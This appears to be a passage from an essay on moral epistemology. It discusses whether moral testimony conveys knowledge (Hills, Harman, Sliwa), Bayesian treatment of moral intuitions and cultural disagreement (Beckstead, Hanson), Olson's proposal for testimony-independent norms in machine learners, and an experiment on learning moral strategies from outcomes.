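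In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) considers several explanations of the unease. There may be no moral knowledge, or testimony may be unable to transmit it. Trusting testimony may damage a person's character, or she may have reason to seek moral understanding instead, which means grasping why an act is wrong. If Eleanor doesn't know whether eating meat is wrong because animals suffer or because they die, she can't judge whether it would be wrong to eat an animal that had lived well and died painlessly. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* connects Hills's view with Kant's demand that people act from duty, which someone who merely does as she is told may fail to meet.

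*Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives knowledge at best, but denies that people would do better to ignore reliable testimony. Eleanor can believe her friend and keep looking for the reason, and knowing the answer may help her find it. Paulina Sliwa also defends deference against Hills, arguing that people who know they are bad at hard moral questions, and that certain friends are better at them, may act more responsibly by deferring. Critics of deference disagree about what is wrong with it. Fileva's *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (2022) defends a moderate pessimism about moral testimony but rejects the explanation based on understanding, along with those based on emotion, virtue and autonomy.

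Harman (2019) argues in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far* that testimony can give people moral knowledge but can't justify a false moral belief. In one of her examples, Kevin asks a senior colleague whether to fail a student who has had serious problems at home. The colleague replies in a single line that it would be wrong, and Kevin comes to know that it would be wrong because she told him.

For most subjects, a source that can give people knowledge can also mislead them into justified false beliefs. Harman denies this for morality because of cases like that of Carl, whose Mafia family has taught him that loyalty is all that matters. Carl kills a shopkeeper who refuses to pay for protection, and Harman thinks he is clearly to blame. If his family's teaching had justified his belief that he was acting rightly, it would be hard to blame him.

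She proposes that ordinary life gives everyone so much evidence of the moral truth that their total evidence never supports a false moral claim. Carl knows how bad his own pain is and how much he wants to go on living. Suppose this evidence favours "killing him is wrong" by 20 to 1, but his family agrees that killing him isn't wrong. If Carl gives their agreement the same weight that the newcomer's village had, it favours their view by at most 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.3 to 1, however many relatives agree. The odds that killing him is wrong are then still at least 8.6 to 1. If the family had instead agreed that it was wrong, their agreement could have raised the odds to as much as 47 to 1.

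This fits a case as extreme as Carl's. It is less convincing for Kevin, whose everyday experience tells him little about when to fail a student. He would seemingly have had as much reason to believe his colleague if she had given the wrong answer. Harman also considers people whose upbringing has distorted their feelings, so that they feel guilty about harmless desires or horrified at helping outsiders. She replies that some of them still come to see the truth for themselves, and that such cultures also teach factual falsehoods, which can justify mistaken views about particular cases. She calls the proposal speculative, and it depends on everyday evidence always being stronger than the influence of a bad upbringing.

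### A rule inferred from many verdicts

The newcomer infers a rule from many verdicts instead of taking one person's word, and she can apply it to cases nobody has mentioned, which Eleanor can't do. If she works out why the villagers condemn lies, for instance because lies damage trust, she can ask herself whether trust matters. This gives her part of what Hills wants.

But she still has only the villagers' word that damaging trust makes a lie wrong. Until she sees this for herself, she understands only why the villagers condemn lies. Using many verdicts protects her from one person's bad temper or poor judgement, but not from a bias that all the villagers share. One well-chosen adviser could be better evidence. If a wise friend were four times as likely to call an act wrong if it was wrong as if it was not, her verdict alone would raise the newcomer's probability that the act is wrong from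 0.5 to 0.80, whereas the whole village could raise it only to 0.70.

### Moral intuitions as noisy data

The newcomer's own reactions may be biased too. Sevilla (2019), in *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics*, describes how Beckstead, a philosopher, treats moral intuitions about particular cases as noisy data. He thinks a moral theory can survive a few counterexamples, just as a curve fitted to scattered measurements doesn't have to pass through every point. People should rely more on their priors when they expect more error in their intuitions, or when they expect a bias of unknown size or direction.

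An example with invented numbers shows why bias matters so much. Suppose the newcomer rates how bad an act is from 0 to 10. Her prior estimate is 2, with a variance of 4, and the intuitions she consults average 8. Each contains random error with a variance of 4. If they also share a bias that might go either way, with variance b, and all these uncertainties follow normal distributions, her new estimate after n intuitions is:

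2 + (8 − 2) × 4 ÷ (4 + 4/n + b)

| Intuitions | Estimate with no shared bias (b = 0) | Estimate with a possible shared bias (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 5.0 |

Without a shared bias, her estimate approaches 8 because random errors average out. A shared bias keeps it at 5 or below, even with a hundred people, because averaging doesn't remove an error they all make.

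Beckstead offers three kinds of evidence that moral intuitions are unreliable. People in the past were confident but badly wrong about slaves, women and homosexuals, including philosophers such as Aristotle, who endorsed slavery. Psychologists have found many biases in human judgement. Philosophers have also shown that some of their firmest moral convictions contradict each other, particularly those about the value of creating more people. Beckstead rejects the suggestion that past errors were mostly due to factual ignorance, partly because he thinks people reach moral judgements emotionally and find reasons for them later. If he is right, Harman can't attribute most of the effect of a bad upbringing to the false facts it teaches.

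Beckstead recommends giving more weight to simplicity and to general hunches about moral theories, but those can be biased too. The newcomer formed her expectations about new rules from rules she had already learned, so her priors may contain the same prejudice as the verdicts. A strong preference for simplicity would also lead her to dismiss real exceptions as noise. Beckstead's argument gives her good reason to be less confident in intuitions, but a weaker reason to trust the beliefs she held before consulting them.

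### Cultures that disagree

In *Choose*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that most people adopt the morality of the culture they grow up in and then treat it as true for all times and places. He gives two reasons to doubt that they acquire these views by anything like Bayesian reasoning.

The first concerns change over time. A rational learner can't predict which way new evidence will shift her estimates, because if she could, she would already have shifted them. Her estimates should therefore roughly follow a random walk, but Hanson says that moral change usually doesn't. Some of that change might come from people thinking of a moral view for the first time, which ordinary updating doesn't cover.

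His second reason is harder to answer. A Bayesian reaches the same conclusion whatever order her evidence comes in, but people give far more weight to what they learn as children than to what they later learn about other cultures. Suppose the newcomer grew up in a village that condemns marrying outsiders, and thinks the village's agreement favours "it is wrong" by 2.3 to 1. If she then learns that an equally reliable and independent village sees nothing wrong with such marriages, her probability that they are wrong should return to 0.5. The hundreds of verdicts she heard as a child shouldn't prevent this, because they all reflect one village's rule.

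Hanson concludes that people must either limit their moral claims to their own culture, admit that they did not form those claims as Bayesians would, become much less certain of them, or explain why they are an exception. One reader replies that cultures have disagreed about science too, yet nobody concludes that modern science is as doubtful as Aztec science. The reader thinks that some cultures reason better than others, and that those that allow free debate have largely come to agree on moral matters.

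This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that disagreement alone requires uncertainty. But people from any culture can check a scientific theory by testing its predictions. To claim the same advantage for her village, the newcomer would need evidence about morality that doesn't come from the village's verdicts.

### Norms that do not rest on testimony

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that an artificial learner must have some basic moral norms that do not depend on testimony. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon posting abuse. Better users might have taught Tay better views, but Olson says it would have been right only by luck, because it would have learned the opposite views just as easily.

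He wants the learner to separate two questions, "what does this population think should be done?" and "what do I think should be done?" Hateful posts are evidence about the first. To answer the second, the learner should trace each moral norm back to a first principle, such as the worth of a human being, and reject any norm that conflicts with such a principle. Conventions have no such basis, so the learner can learn them entirely from others.

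Olson proposes testing this by training a system on correct verdicts and then on the same verdicts reversed. A good learner should change its judgements about conventions, such as what to wear to a meeting, but still reject hitting people with a bat. It should also reject exceptions such as "you can harm others in a coffeeshop".

In Bayesian terms, the first principles have a prior of 1, so no verdict can lower their probability. This protects the learner from bad teachers, but it would also prevent the learner from correcting a mistaken principle. The principles also have to be very abstract, and the learner still needs experience to work out what counts as harm. A clever opponent could teach the learner that insults do no harm without changing the principle that harming people is wrong.

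Olson himself raises the further objection that if programmers supply the principles, the learner is still relying on other people's judgement and has merely given the programmers a higher status than everyone else. He answers that abstract principles depend less on one society's outlook, but accepts that the objection is serious.

### Learning from what happens next

People can also learn from the results of their own decisions. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments on this with a total of 2,328 participants, who received no praise or blame and had nobody to imitate. In each of 13 realistic dilemmas, participants chose between following a moral rule and breaking it because the benefits seemed to outweigh the costs, then read what happened. For one group, breaking the rule always turned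 out well and following it always turned out badly. For the other group, the outcomes were reversed.

In the first experiment, the share of participants making the cost–benefit choice rose from 51.8 to 68.2 per cent between the first and last dilemmas when such choices succeeded. It fell from 55.7 to 44.3 per cent when they failed.

One of the researchers' models uses Bayesian inference to estimate separately how often each way of deciding leads to a good outcome, much as the newcomer estimated the share of a group's rules that were act-based. In the second experiment, this model best described 79 per cent of participants in the group where cost–benefit choices succeeded. In the group where following rules succeeded, it best described only 19 per cent, and most of the others seemed to learn whether to act or refrain.

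The lessons carried over to other decisions, but only for some participants. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between a charity promoting trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers and a charity for conventional medical research. Those who had seen cost–benefit choices succeed gave the first charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 in the other group. In the third experiment, which had twice as many participants, the overall effect on donations was not significant, but there was a significant effect among those who had learned about ways of deciding. In the fourth, the effect for such learners persisted in an apparently unrelated study about two hours later, so they were probably not just trying to please the experimenters.

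Maier and colleagues show that outcomes influence moral decisions, but not that people learn from outcomes which decisions are right. The researchers arranged for one approach always to succeed, whereas real results are mixed and often slow to appear. Participants also needed to know already that it is good when people are helped and bad when they are hurt. Someone who thinks promises must be kept whatever the consequences can accept that keeping one turned out badly without concluding that it was wrong.

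Outcomes can still help the newcomer check the villagers' reliability. Suppose they say that marrying outsiders is wrong because it makes the couple's children miserable. If she finds that these children are as happy as any others, the villagers' reason fails, no matter how many of them repeat it, and she should also trust them less about other rules they defend by predicting harm. But if the villagers say such marriages are wrong even when everyone is happy, looking at the children will not show whether the villagers are right.
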